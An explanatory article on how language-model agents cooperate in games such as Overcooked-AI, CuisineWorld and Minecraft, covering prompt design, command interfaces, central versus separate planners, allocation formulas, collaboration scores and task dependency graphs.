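# Teams of language-model agents in video games, and how human players join them

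## Shared game worlds and how a language model plays in them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also control characters in video games. Researchers call such a character an agent. A program gives the model a description of the game, the model chooses the next action, and the program carries it out. Several agents can work toward one goal in the same game world, and a person can join them as another player or give them orders. Much of the research is about teamwork, because players who do well alone can still interfere with each other.

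Suppose three cooks, one person and two agents, share a kitchen and have an order for onion soup that will soon expire. The pot holds two onions and needs a third, so the person picks one up and heads for the pot. Each agent's model has received a description of the same kitchen, which makes bringing one more onion the obvious next job, so both agents may do the same. Two of the three onions are then useless, and because nobody has fetched a plate, the finished soup sits in the pot until the order expires, even though each cook made a sensible choice.

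### Kitchens and Minecraft

The kitchen comes from *Overcooked*, a 2016 game in which up to four players cook and serve a queue of orders, each within a short time window. Stations lie far apart or behind obstacles, so passing an ingredient across a counter is often faster than carrying it around. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a comparison of test environments, notes that players depend on one another more as they progress through the levels.

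Most researchers use a much simpler copy of Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced Overcooked-AI, a two-player version on a grid, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). At each time step a player moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of them. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. A test game usually lasts 400 steps. If both players try to enter the same square, neither moves, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024).

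There are five layouts, and they are difficult in different ways:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, where they have to agree on a direction of travel.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each player closer to different jobs.
- Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that neither player can serve a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards players who pass onions over the counter.

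This version left out the commercial game's expiring orders, and the players just make as many onion soups as they can. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomato orders, which made new mistakes possible. In one example, a person is cooking tomato soup and the agent drops in onions anyway, making the soup worthless. *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) brought back expiring orders in CuisineWorld, a text-based kitchen built for language models and larger teams.

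*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) both still report results on the five original layouts. This makes it easier to compare methods across seven years, but two cooks making soup in five small rooms is a narrow basis for claims about teamwork in general. There are also new kitchens, such as *DuoCook* (2026), a visual planning benchmark whose maps were made with help from the language model Claude Opus 5.

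Minecraft is a far more open world, made of blocks. Players dig up materials, craft tools, cook food and build whatever they like. Most items depend on other items. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a diamond sword, for which a player first needs wood, a crafting table, stone, smelted iron and finally diamonds. A team can share out this work, but its members can also get in each other's way. In *Collaborating Action by Action*, White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) set cooking, crafting and building tasks for teams of two to five agents on their platform MINDcraft. They mention clashes that arise when there is milk for only one cake or when the agents can't all use the furnace at once. Such tasks don't have the built-in time pressure of a kitchen, but *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration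 in Minecraft* (2026) presents a benchmark that adds it.

*AgentWorld* (2026) uses a larger world, a simulated online role-playing game in which 3 to 20 agents with different roles have to coordinate over 25 to 55 rounds. The best of four leading models completed 52% of the tasks, and fewer than a third of its agents' actions contributed to completing them.

The first AI partners in Overcooked-AI, in 2019, were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error over many games, often with copies of themselves as partners. Carroll and colleagues found that such agents did very well with their own copies and much worse with a program that imitated human play. Agents trained with a model of human play did better in simulation and, by a smaller margin, in a study with 60 people. Language models arrived in 2023. Sweetser's *Large Language Models and Video Games* (2024) reviewed 76 papers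 on the subject, nearly all from that year. Seven dealt with collaboration or coordination, including studies of language-model cooks in Overcooked-AI and a multi-agent team in Minecraft.

### One decision, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the program around it has to translate in both directions. In the kitchen, the program writes out the game's internal state, for example that the first agent is at the counter holding an onion, that the pot contains two onions, and how many steps are left for the soup order. Minecraft contains too much to write out in full, so agents in MINDcraft request most of their information with queries, for example about nearby blocks or what they could craft from the items they hold. White and colleagues chose this design to keep the text short and relevant.

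The description goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives at each decision. The prompt also contains the rules, the goal, the available commands, often a worked example, and some history of earlier states, actions and any messages from teammates. The history matters because the model keeps no record of the game between calls. If the person said two minutes ago that they would handle the onions, and the program has since cut that message to save space, the message has no effect on the decision.

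The model then replies, perhaps with some reasoning followed by a command to put the onion in the pot. The program has to find the command in the reply. Gong and colleagues used pattern matching, because the replies of 2023 models also contained stray reasoning and sometimes apologies for earlier mistakes. Their program then checked whether the command was possible. If an agent with empty hands tried to put down an onion, for example, the model got an error message.

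If the command passes the check, ordinary code finds a route to the pot, walks the character there, turns it to face the pot and performs the interaction. A high-level action that code or a trained controller turns into movements is called a skill.

Finally, the program records what happened and adds it to the next prompt. If the person reached the pot first, the agent's command fails, the feedback includes the reason, and the model can now choose to fetch a plate. Without the feedback, the model may issue the same command again, as Gong and colleagues saw when they removed it. Timing also matters, because if the program calls the model only when a skill has ended, the agent will carry its onion all the way to a pot that filled up long before.

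### Commands instead of key presses

An agent can also play the way a person does, from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. The Minecraft agent in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) does this at 20 actions a second. The one in *GROW* (2026) receives only the screen's pixels, with no coordinates or other internal game data, and predicts four steps of key presses and mouse movements at a time. Models like these need special training. At 20 actions a second, a ten-second walk takes 200 actions, and few designers want to use a large language model for that.

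Most systems for teams therefore give the model a set of commands it can use. White and colleagues give the example of handing four oak logs to a player called Randy. In lower-level code, the agent would have to find Randy, walk over to him, find the logs in its inventory and drop four of them. In MINDcraft, the model writes a single command, givePlayer, with the player's name, the item and the number. The platform has 47 commands and queries.

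Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, write this two-level arrangement as two choices in sequence:

A ~ π_high( · | observation, instruction), then a ~ π_low( · | observation, A)

The large model (π_high) picks an abstract action A, such as "chop down the tree", based on its observations and instructions. A smaller controller (π_low) then picks each key press or mouse movement a from the current observation and A. The abstract action can be a whole skill, a verb with a target position on the screen ("mine the block at this point"), or a bare movement such as "go forward". Wang and colleagues compared several of these levels of abstraction in Minecraft and found that none was best for every task. They also point out that a poor controller limits the whole agent, however good the plan.

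Commands make it practical to test teamwork with a general-purpose model, but they also remove some of the teamwork. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), crafting and smelting succeed automatically whenever the agent has the right items and names a valid action. In CuisineWorld, every agent can reach every location at any time, so nobody blocks a corridor. Yet blocked corridors were a large part of the trouble when people played with the agents of 2019. Carroll and colleagues describe agents in Coordination Ring that kept colliding with the human player until the human gave way. They also tested a planning program that computed nearly perfect joint plans. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with a model of human play, and much of the loss seemed to come from planning for a partner who moved optimally, when human play is much slower.

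So a good score in a command-based test is evidence that the model can divide up work and put tasks in order, but only weak evidence that people would enjoy sharing a narrow kitchen with the agent. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the controller may have carried out a good plan badly. Commands usually rely on a programming interface to the game, and *VistaWise* (2025) points out that not every game offers one. The skills in *VistaWise* instead use the mouse and keyboard to operate the ordinary desktop version of Minecraft.

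### Who plans, and with what information

With two or more agents, the designer must choose between a central planner and separate planners. A central planner is one model that receives the whole game state and issues a command to every agent. With separate planners, each agent decides from its own observations and coordinates with the others by sending messages or watching them. In the opening scene, a central planner could send one agent for the onion and the other for the plate in a single reply. But it can't command a human teammate, so it has to guess or ask what that person will do next.

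How hard the guessing is depends on what each player can observe. Overcooked-AI is fully observable, so both players can see the entire kitchen, including what the other is carrying. Minecraft is usually partially observable. Each agent has only part of the information, such as its own surroundings and belongings, so it may not know that its teammate has already found iron. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) concludes from this that agents have to distinguish between observations to act on and information to pass on.

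Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with a partner one has never trained or practised with, such as a stranger in an online game. Carroll and colleagues use two toy games to explain why this is harder than playing against a stranger. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the human's strongest reply and expects 3 points, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses the option worth 8 points, which requires the human to do their part, but the human blunders and both get 1.

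Current language models can manage only some kinds of ad hoc teamwork. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 with simulated partners in an Overcooked kitchen where two cooks had to settle on one of three salads without exchanging messages. The model succeeded every time with partners that stuck to a fixed recipe. With partners that adapted to it and could make all three salads, it succeeded in 89% of games, largely because it could pick a salad and let the partner follow. When each partner could make only some of the salads, and the model had to work out which, its success rate fell to 33%, though it rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth. A reinforcement-learning agent trained for this kind of situation reached 77%.

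Live play adds latency, the delay between a change in the game and the agent's response. At 20 actions a second, a model that takes two seconds to reply misses 40 chances to act. Many tests avoid this problem by making the game wait. In Gong and colleagues' study with human players, the clock advanced one step each time the player clicked a button, so that GPT-4's response time would not affect what people thought of the agents. This is a reasonable way to test how well the model plans, but it doesn't test whether the agent could keep up in live play.

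### Three ways for a person to take part

A person can join the agents as a fellow worker. In a cooking game, the person controls their own cook, and the agents learn about them through the game state, which shows, for example, that the person is at the counter holding a plate. Nobody needs to say anything, and success depends on how well each side reads the other's behaviour. People played this way in the 2019 Overcooked-AI study.

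A person can instead give orders without doing any of the work. Gong and colleagues show a player acting as head chef and telling the agents to make a mixed juice. The player's words go into the prompt as instructions, and the main difficulty is turning a loose request into commands that fit the current state of the kitchen.

A person can also talk to the agents while playing alongside them, which is probably how most players would want to play. The Minecraft version of MindAgent allows this through speech recognition. The prompt then includes the player's instructions and earlier dialogue, and the game state includes the player's belongings. These two sources of information about the player can conflict. For example, if a player says "I'll do the onions", then notices a finished soup and picks up a plate, the agent has to decide whether the player still plans to do the onions.

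## One language model that directs the whole team

A central planner can stop two cooks from fetching the same onion. In MindAgent, a system that Gong and colleagues built in 2023, GPT-4 was the planner and gave the agents new commands at every step. Gong and colleagues formally treat the game as a decision problem for one player who can observe everything and, in effect, controls all the cooks.

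When one language model directs the whole team, the agents don't need to talk to each other, but the model has to fit compatible commands for all of them into a single reply. If each agent has 20 commands to choose from, two agents have 400 possible combinations and four have 160,000. The model doesn't go through them one by one, but a larger team still gives it more ways to make a mistake.

### The kitchen and its five commands

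Gong and colleagues adapted CuisineWorld's rules and recipes from a fan-written wiki about Overcooked, simplifying them. CuisineWorld has 33 dishes, 27 ingredients and ten types of location: a storage area, a serving table and eight kinds of cooking tool, such as pans and blenders. Its 12 levels are divided equally into four grades of difficulty, which depend mainly on the number of tools involved. Tuna sashimi, for example, is just chopped tuna, while pork pasta takes several tools.

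An agent can follow five commands: move to any location in the kitchen (goto), take an item (get), put down everything it is holding (put), turn on a tool (activate), or do nothing for a step (noop). An agent that is busy with a tool, for example chopping fruit, ignores commands until it has finished.

A team of three needs three commands per step, and the game carries them out in the order the model lists them. The order matters when two agents use the same tool. If one agent is to empty the pot and another to refill it, the model has to list the command to empty it first.

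New orders arrive at a fixed interval, and each expires after a time that depends on how complicated the dish is. An order is completed if the right dish reaches the serving table in time, and otherwise it fails. Future orders are hidden from the model, so it can't schedule the whole game at the start.

### What GPT-4 received, and what happened to its reply

The prompt begins with the recipes for the level, which list the ingredients, tools and product of each stage. The instructions then explain the commands and tools, name everything the agents can take from storage or make along the way, and tell the model to pay attention to feedback. Gong and colleagues repeated the most important rules several times and added hints, which they call "inference knowledge", about avoiding mistakes and working together efficiently. The prompt ends with a demonstration in which agents make one dish from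 start to finish over several steps. The dish isn't on the current level, so the model can't simply copy the sequence.

The other parts of the prompt change during play. The current state lists where the agents are, what they are holding, what each tool contains, which tools are in use, and any error message from the previous step. The memory records earlier states and actions, but only for a fixed number of recent steps, because the history of a whole game was too long for the models of 2023. This limit does less harm in a fully visible kitchen. If an agent put rice in a pot long ago, the current state still lists the rice, though the prompt may no longer show which order it was for.

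If GPT-4's reply failed the program's check, the model received an error message. For example, a reply with two commands for the same agent produced "agent ids cannot be the same". Successful actions also produced short messages, such as "collect finish".

Gong and colleagues tested how much these parts contributed by removing or shortening them one at a time, with two agents on level 3. The full prompt scored 0.764 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.714 without the hints and 0.710 with the demonstration cut to two steps. Two steps show little more than the format of a reply, so GPT-4 could evidently cook from the recipes without an example of a finished dish. Removing the feedback lowered the score far more, to 0.311, and the team completed only 5 of 7 orders even when they arrived at the slowest rate.

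The number of agents in the demonstration didn't have to match the size of the team either. Teams of four scored 0.851 with a two-agent demonstration and 0.848 with a four-agent one. Teams of three did somewhat worse with a two-agent demonstration than with a three-agent one, scoring 0.775 against 0.822.

### The allocation problem on paper

Gong and colleagues also write the planner's job as an optimisation problem. There are P orders, N agents, and M_p subtasks in order p. The planner has to choose the values of v that maximise the total utility:

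maximise Σ_p Σ_i Σ_m u_pim · v_pim

subject to:

Σ_p Σ_i Σ_m τ_pim · v_pim ≤ T_max

Σ_i v_pim ≤ 1 for every subtask m of every order p

v_pim = 0 or 1

Here p is an order, i is an agent and m is a subtask. v_pim is 1 if agent i gets subtask m of order p, and 0 otherwise. The utility u_pim is the quality of the agent's work minus its cost, q_pim − c_pim, or minus infinity if the agent can't do the subtask. The execution time is τ_pim, and T_max is the time limit. The second constraint prevents two agents from getting the same subtask.

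Suppose two agents have one order to fill, tuna with rice. Agent 1 is already holding the tuna, so it would finish chopping it sooner. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Subtask | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the tuna | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| Cook the rice | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Combine and serve | 1 step | 2 steps |

If every subtask has a quality of 10 and a cost equal to its number of steps, agent 1 has a utility of 8 for the tuna and 9 for serving, and agent 2 has a utility of 7 for the rice. This allocation has the highest total utility, 24. In the formula, v is 1 for these three pairings and 0 for the others.

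Now suppose the order expires after four steps. The team can finish in time if agent 1 chops the tuna while agent 2 cooks the rice, which is ready after step 3, and agent 1 serves the dish in step 4. But the formula as printed rules out this plan because it applies the time limit to the agents' combined labour, which is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 steps. It therefore ignores the time saved by working in parallel, which is the main reason to have a second agent. The best allocation within the printed limit is for agent 1 to chop the tuna and serve it without the rice, for a utility of 17.

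A separate limit for each agent would solve part of the problem. Each agent in the example works for three steps, so the plan would fit within a four-step limit. It would also fit within a three-step limit, but the agents can't finish that quickly because agent 1 has to wait for the rice before serving. The formula has no start times and no constraints on the order of subtasks, which is the kind of information a task graph provides. It also gives credit for subtasks when nobody serves the dish, whereas CuisineWorld counts only finished orders.

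*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the formula with the same time limit. Both papers state that no method can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows too quickly as the number of orders and agents increases. But the printed version is a variant of the knapsack problem, and because CuisineWorld games last only 60 steps, ordinary code could solve it exactly if given the numbers. The game's actual kitchen is much harder to schedule because it has waiting times and unknown future orders.

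MindAgent's prompt describes the problem to GPT-4 in words, with rules in place of the constraints and messages such as "collect finish" in place of numerical rewards. GPT-4 then proposes the next commands without solving the formula. The program checks whether the commands are possible, but not whether they are the best ones. The formula is useful for describing what a planner should achieve, but it doesn't explain how MindAgent chose its actions.

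Amayuelas and colleagues tested language models on a simpler allocation problem, in which the model received a table of costs and had to assign each agent exactly one task. The correct answers came from the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that always finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. Larger models generally found this assignment more often. Invalid answers included ones that gave an agent two tasks, left out a task or made up a lower cost. So when reliable costs are available, it makes more sense to assign the tasks with ordinary code. A language model is more useful in a new kitchen, where it can start from recipes and rules without anyone working out the costs first.

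### How the collaboration score works

Gong and colleagues wanted to know how well the planner copes as orders arrive faster. They ran each level at five rates, from relaxed to overwhelming, and averaged the share of orders completed. This is the collaboration score, or CoS:

CoS = (1/M) Σ_k completed_k / (completed_k + failed_k)

M is the number of rates, which is five, and k stands for each rate in turn. With two agents on level 3, GPT-4's team completed 10 of 26 orders at the fastest rate, then 10 of 17, 11 of 13, 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 as the rate slowed. The shares are 0.385, 0.588, 0.846, 1 and 1, which average 0.764.

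The number of completed orders hardly changes, from 10 at the fastest rate to 11 at the slowest. These two agents could make 10 to 12 dishes, and most of the variation comes from how many orders the game gave them. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of rates. Without the fastest rate, the same play would score 0.859. CoS is reasonable for comparing teams that face the same orders, but a score of 0.7 on one level and 0.6 on another doesn't mean that the team worked together better on the first.

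### More agents, almost the same score

Averaged over the 12 levels, GPT-4 scored 0.673 with two agents, 0.694 with three and 0.692 with four. Gong and colleagues conclude that more agents generally lead to better collaboration. The results support this only weakly, since doubling the team from two agents to four added 0.019 and the scores are averages over three games. The table shows the average share of orders completed at each rate.

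| Rate of orders | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.349 |
| Fast | 0.486 | 0.549 | 0.590 |
| Medium | 0.709 | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Slow | 0.912 | 0.846 | 0.875 |
| Slowest | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.859 |
| CoS | 0.673 | 0.694 | 0.692 |

Extra agents helped the team when there was a lot to do but otherwise hindered it. Perhaps GPT-4 gave the spare agents unnecessary jobs that tied up tools and ingredients, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. Even when orders came in at the fastest rate, the gain was modest. Across all 12 levels, teams of two agents completed 123 orders, teams of three completed 141 and teams of four completed 137.

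The effect of adding agents also varied widely between levels. On level 2, the score dropped from 0.687 with two agents to 0.505 with four. Level 3, which Gong and colleagues also used for their prompt tests and their study with human players, was unusually favourable to larger teams, and its score rose from 0.764 with two agents to 0.822 with three and 0.848 with four. The fourth agent lowered the score on nine of the 12 levels. It is safer to conclude that a third agent often helped GPT-4 a little and a fourth usually didn't.

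Small differences in score also need some caution because the paper reports two results for GPT-4 with two agents on level 3. The result is 0.686 in its comparison of language models and 0.764 elsewhere, with slightly different counts. The differences between models were much larger. In the same comparison, Claude 2 scored 0.313, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 completed no orders.

Gong and colleagues then moved the system to Minecraft, where two agents called Alex and Steve hunted animals, cooked the meat in a furnace and put it in a chest. The commands were different, for example killMob and putFuelFurnace, but GPT-4 still directed both agents. The score was 0.581, with 19.5% of orders completed when they arrived fastest and 83.3% when they arrived slowest. Animals and blocks reappeared nearby after the agents had used them, so the agents had little need to explore. The experiment is evidence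 that the method works with another set of commands, but little evidence of how well a central planner would do in an ordinary Minecraft world.

### Better models can direct larger teams

GPT-4's difficulty with extra agents in these 2023 results was partly a limitation of the model. In 2025, Amayuelas and colleagues returned to CuisineWorld and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet command between one and six agents. It completed 26 orders with one agent, 49 with two, 66 with three and 98 with six. GPT-4o completed 20 orders with one agent and 48 with four, but only 40 with six.

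*COOP²* (2026) also suggests that central direction needs a capable model. It compared leader models that assigned jobs to worker models, which collected resources for a shared score. GPT-5.4-mini gave workers jobs for which they didn't yet have the tools or prerequisites, and the workers sometimes attempted them anyway. GPT-5.4 made fewer such mistakes and moved on to advanced resources earlier. The workers could have noticed that they had no suitable tool, but workers that simply follow their leader don't catch its mistakes.

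### Fewer model calls

Gong and colleagues chose a central planner partly to make fewer model calls. If four agents each have their own model, a game of 60 steps takes up to 240 calls, plus any needed for exchanging messages. One central model needs about 60. Its description of the kitchen covers all four agents, but the recipes and rules appear once per step instead of four times.

Amayuelas and colleagues compared the dollar costs of central planning, separate agents, and a mixed arrangement in which a strong model wrote a general plan and cheaper models chose the individual actions. The strong model revised its plan only when an order arrived, expired or was completed.

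| Who decides | Orders, 1 agent | Orders, 6 agents | Cost, 6 agents | Orders per dollar, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 commands everyone | 26 | 98 | $27.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o commands everyone | 20 | 40 | $15.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B separately for each agent | 14 | 40 | $26.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 plans, Llama 70B acts | 21 | 77 | $15.9 | 4.8 |

When the team grew from one agent to six, the cost of having Claude control all the agents rose from $17.5 to $27.1. The cost of running separate agents rose sevenfold, from $3.7 to $26.0. Completed orders are harder to compare because the central planners were stronger models than the separate agents, as Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge. Claude might also have done well with one copy per agent, but the experiment didn't test that.

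The mixed arrangement looks like the best value, because it completed about a fifth fewer orders than Claude alone at well under two thirds of the cost. In the comparison by Amayuelas and colleagues that used GPT-4o as the planner, agents also spent fewer steps idle when they chose their own actions. The strong model decides only the general division of work, so it doesn't have to choose a useful action for every agent at every step.

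Central planning also avoids misunderstandings between agents. Separate agents have to message each other to agree on who does what, or guess correctly, and this takes time and costs money. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* tested both arrangements with teams of two to eight agents that had different tools, speeds and ranges of vision.

*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* compared GPT-5.1 as a central planner with separate planners, in tests where the game paused while the models generated responses. When the team had to build a shelter before a flood or lava reached it, the central planner succeeded in 42% of tasks and separate planners in 24%. When the team had to mine blocks that soon vanished, the central planner succeeded in 62% and separate planners in 54%. According to the paper, separate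 planners spent most of the available time on planning and negotiation. They did better only in a fight against a boss monster, where they succeeded in 40% of tasks and the central planner in 28%.

### What the planner can know, and how soon

CuisineWorld is nearly ideal for a central planner because the prompt contains the state of the whole kitchen. In the Minecraft test just described, the planner knew only what its agents reported. If no agent was near the lava, the planner couldn't know where it was coming from. An ordinary scheduling program with complete information about events succeeded in 91% of the shelter tasks, more than twice the rate of GPT-5.1. The program's hand-written rules probably explain some of that gap, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of information alone.

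If the central model misjudges the situation, the error affects every agent. In one example from *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams, the central planner misjudged the team's progress and all the robots stood idle. The team was also slow to recover when an object it needed was missing. With separate planners, one robot could make the same error while the others kept working. The central system also performed worse as the number of robots and the length of the prompt increased.

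Waiting for reports causes further delays. In the Minecraft test, the central planner made a new plan only after every agent had finished its action and reported back. An agent might mine its block in two seconds and then stand idle while a slower teammate crossed the map. Agents spent a larger share of their time idle as the team grew. A planner could instead give each agent a new command as it finishes, but this requires more calls and gives up part of the saving.

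The advantage of central planning also shrinks when the game doesn't pause for decisions. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four characters that had to collect coins while turrets fired at them. A central model did better than four separate ones when the game paused for each decision, but much of the gain disappeared when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds, central planning brought little or no benefit and sometimes made results worse. The central model takes longer to respond because it has to process a prompt about four characters and write four sets of actions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical response time rose from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. The separate models couldn't communicate, so the comparison probably overstates the central planner's advantage in paused play.

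*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) used Pico Park, a cooperative puzzle game, to compare one central planner with separate planners that could talk to each other. Both arrangements used the same language model and small trained controllers, with teams of two to eight agents. The separate planners performed better without slowing the system down, and the central planner was the bottleneck. The model was Qwen-VL-2.5-72B, which is weaker than the leading models of 2026, and a stronger one might cope better with eight agents.

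A central planner can still work in live play if its decisions are simple enough. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, directed two agents in a shooting game where teams of two fight over a zone. About twice a second, the model assigned each agent one of four skills: move to the zone, fight, defend the zone, or retreat to find health. Trained controllers handled movement and aiming, and updated their actions 12.5 times a second. The prompt described health as high, medium or low instead of an exact number, to keep the decision easy.

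This team won 46.4% of its games and lost 51.5% against a hand-written behaviour tree, a set of prioritised rules common in commercial games. Hösch and colleagues call the two statistically equivalent, but their test only failed to find a reliable difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The language model needed no hand-written tactical rules beyond the guidelines in its prompt. The team also won 67% of games against agents that had learned the whole game by trial and error and had no central planner. Those agents had the best ratio of kills to deaths but lost most of their games, because winning depended on holding the zone as a team.

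Overall, the evidence favours a central planner when the team is small, the model is capable and has a good view of the game, and it has either time to think or only a few options. A central planner is a worse fit for large teams in a fast or partly hidden world.

### A teammate who doesn't take orders

A central planner can't command a human teammate, so it can choose v only for its agents and has to predict v for the person. It therefore can't enforce the constraint against duplicated work, which depended on one model writing both commands. Suppose agent 2 in the tuna example is a human player. The planner sends agent 1 to chop the tuna, and its plan requires the person to cook the rice. If the person starts chopping tuna as well, nobody is cooking the rice.

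The planner can correct its plan once the person's choice is visible. In the playable version of CuisineWorld, the program can compare the kitchen before and after an action to work out what a person has just done, but not what they will do next. A person who walks toward the storage area might be going for rice, tuna or something for another order, and the planner has to send agent 1 somewhere before it knows which.

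A planner that always waits for everyone to report back will leave every agent idle if a person stops to read a recipe or wanders off, until that person returns. The planner therefore needs to treat the person's work as uncertain and give its agents jobs that will be useful whether or not the person finishes theirs. For example, agent 1 could finish the tuna and then check the rice pot before starting the next order.

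The planner also has no information about how good the human player is. Amayuelas and colleagues studied a similar problem with teams of stronger and weaker language models. The planner had trouble inferring from play alone which workers were reliable, and it allocated work more efficiently when the prompt included their earlier success rates. A game could collect these figures for a regular player, but for a newcomer the planner would have to start with a guess. A poor guess could give a beginner the hardest job in the kitchen or leave an expert with nothing to do.

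## Splitting a goal into subtasks that depend on one another

A planner can give every agent a job that suits it but still assign a job too early, such as cooking a rabbit before anyone has caught it. MindAgent's allocation formula allows this because it doesn't include which subtasks must come first. A plain list of subtasks has the same problem. If three agents take the first three items, one may not have the materials it needs yet, and the other two may need the same furnace.

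### A rabbit stew as a graph

Many systems arrange the subtasks in a directed acyclic graph. Each subtask is a node, and an arrow (an edge) from one node to another means that the team has to finish the first subtask before it can start the second. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop. If cooking and serving each had to wait for the other, neither could start.

Rabbit stew in Minecraft, for example, requires a cooked rabbit, a baked potato, a carrot, a mushroom and a bowl. Sportskeeda's *How to make rabbit stew in Minecraft* says the recipe doesn't work with raw rabbit or raw potato. The times in the table are invented, except for the ten seconds in the furnace.

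| Subtask | Time | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt a rabbit | 60 s | nothing |
| Cook the rabbit | 10 s | the hunt |
| Dig up a potato | 20 s | nothing |
| Bake the potato | 10 s | the digging |
| Pick a carrot | 20 s | nothing |
| Find a mushroom | 40 s | nothing |
| Make a bowl | 30 s | nothing |
| Craft the stew | 5 s | both cooked items, the carrot, the mushroom and the bowl |

Drawn as a diagram, the subtasks form five separate lines that meet at the stew. Five subtasks don't depend on any others, so up to five agents could start at once. The longest chain runs from the hunt through the furnace to the stew and takes 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 seconds, so no team can finish faster than that, however large it is.

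The total work is 195 seconds, if an agent waits at the furnace while its food cooks. In general, the time T that n agents need has two lower limits:

T ≥ max(L, W/n)

L is the length of the longest chain and W is the total work. One agent needs 195 seconds for the stew. Two need at least 105, because the subtasks don't divide evenly. Three can do it in 75 if one handles the rabbit, another the potato and carrot, and the third the mushroom and bowl. A fourth agent would save no time at all. (All of this ignores the time it takes to hand over the ingredients.)

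The longest chain gives the true minimum time only if there are enough agents and tools, as Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*. According to the Minecraft Wiki's *Furnace* page, a furnace smelts one item every ten seconds. Suppose the team has all its ingredients, but the rabbit and potato are raw. The longest chain is now 15 seconds, but with one furnace the stew takes 25. Adding an arrow from the rabbit to the potato would stop both from needing the furnace at once, but it would also force the team to cook the rabbit first when either order would work. Lin and colleagues suggest using a Petri net, a richer kind of diagram, to represent limited resources, though building a second furnace is simpler.

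### What long chains do to real teams

Tests in Minecraft show the same limit. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents with one on eight collecting and crafting tasks. Three agents took 13.7 minutes to get a set of diamond armour, and one agent took 28.3. For a set of iron tools, three agents took 7.8 minutes and one took 8.5, a difference well within the variation between games. Three agents were not much more than twice as fast as one on any task. Li and colleagues attribute this to chains of dependent steps and agents getting in each other's way. Having a team probably helped most with the armour because it takes 24 diamonds, and agents can split up to look for them.

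When each step of a task depends on the one before, adding planners can make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system on the same computing budget. The multi-agent systems did 39% to 70% worse than single agents on a Minecraft crafting test, but up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up. The crafting test, *Plancraft* (2024), has only one character, who takes one action at a time. Additional models could give advice but could not act in parallel, so the result is better evidence about several models planning for one character than about teams of characters.

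Ordinary code finds the longest chain more reliably than a language model does. Lin and colleagues gave language models about 1,600 everyday tasks, with the duration and order of the steps, and asked for the shortest possible completion time. GPT-4 got 13% right from the question alone and 66% after seeing worked solutions. When the solutions also showed it how to write out the graph first, it got 78%. Accuracy still dropped steeply on larger graphs, which a short program solves exactly. For a game team, getting the right graph is the harder problem.

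### VillagerAgent, step by step

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *VillagerAgent*, had a language model write the graph during play. Their system is a central planner that hands out subtasks, but each agent chooses its own actions within its subtask. It works in rounds:

1. The model receives the goal, a summary of the surroundings and the state of each agent. It replies with a list of subtasks, each with a description, milestones, the numbers of any subtasks that have to come first, and the agents who could do it.
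2. Ordinary code turns the list into a graph. It draws an arrow from each required subtask to the one that needs it.
3. Code then looks for subtasks that are ready, meaning that they have no predecessors or that all their predecessors have succeeded.
4. The model matches ready subtasks with free agents, taking into account where the agents are, what they are carrying and what they have done before. The chosen agents all start at once.
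5. Each agent alternates between acting and observing for up to six turns or 120 seconds. The model then reviews the agent's actions and judges whether the subtask succeeded.
6. The system updates its written summary of each agent and combines what the agents can see into one picture of the world. The model receives this along with lists of the subtasks that succeeded and failed, and writes new ones.

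The graphs are small because the prompt limits the model to as many new subtasks per round as there are agents, so a team of two gets at most two. This makes the plan easy to change, but the system never plans all the steps for the stew in advance. Much of the ordering probably comes from replanning every round.

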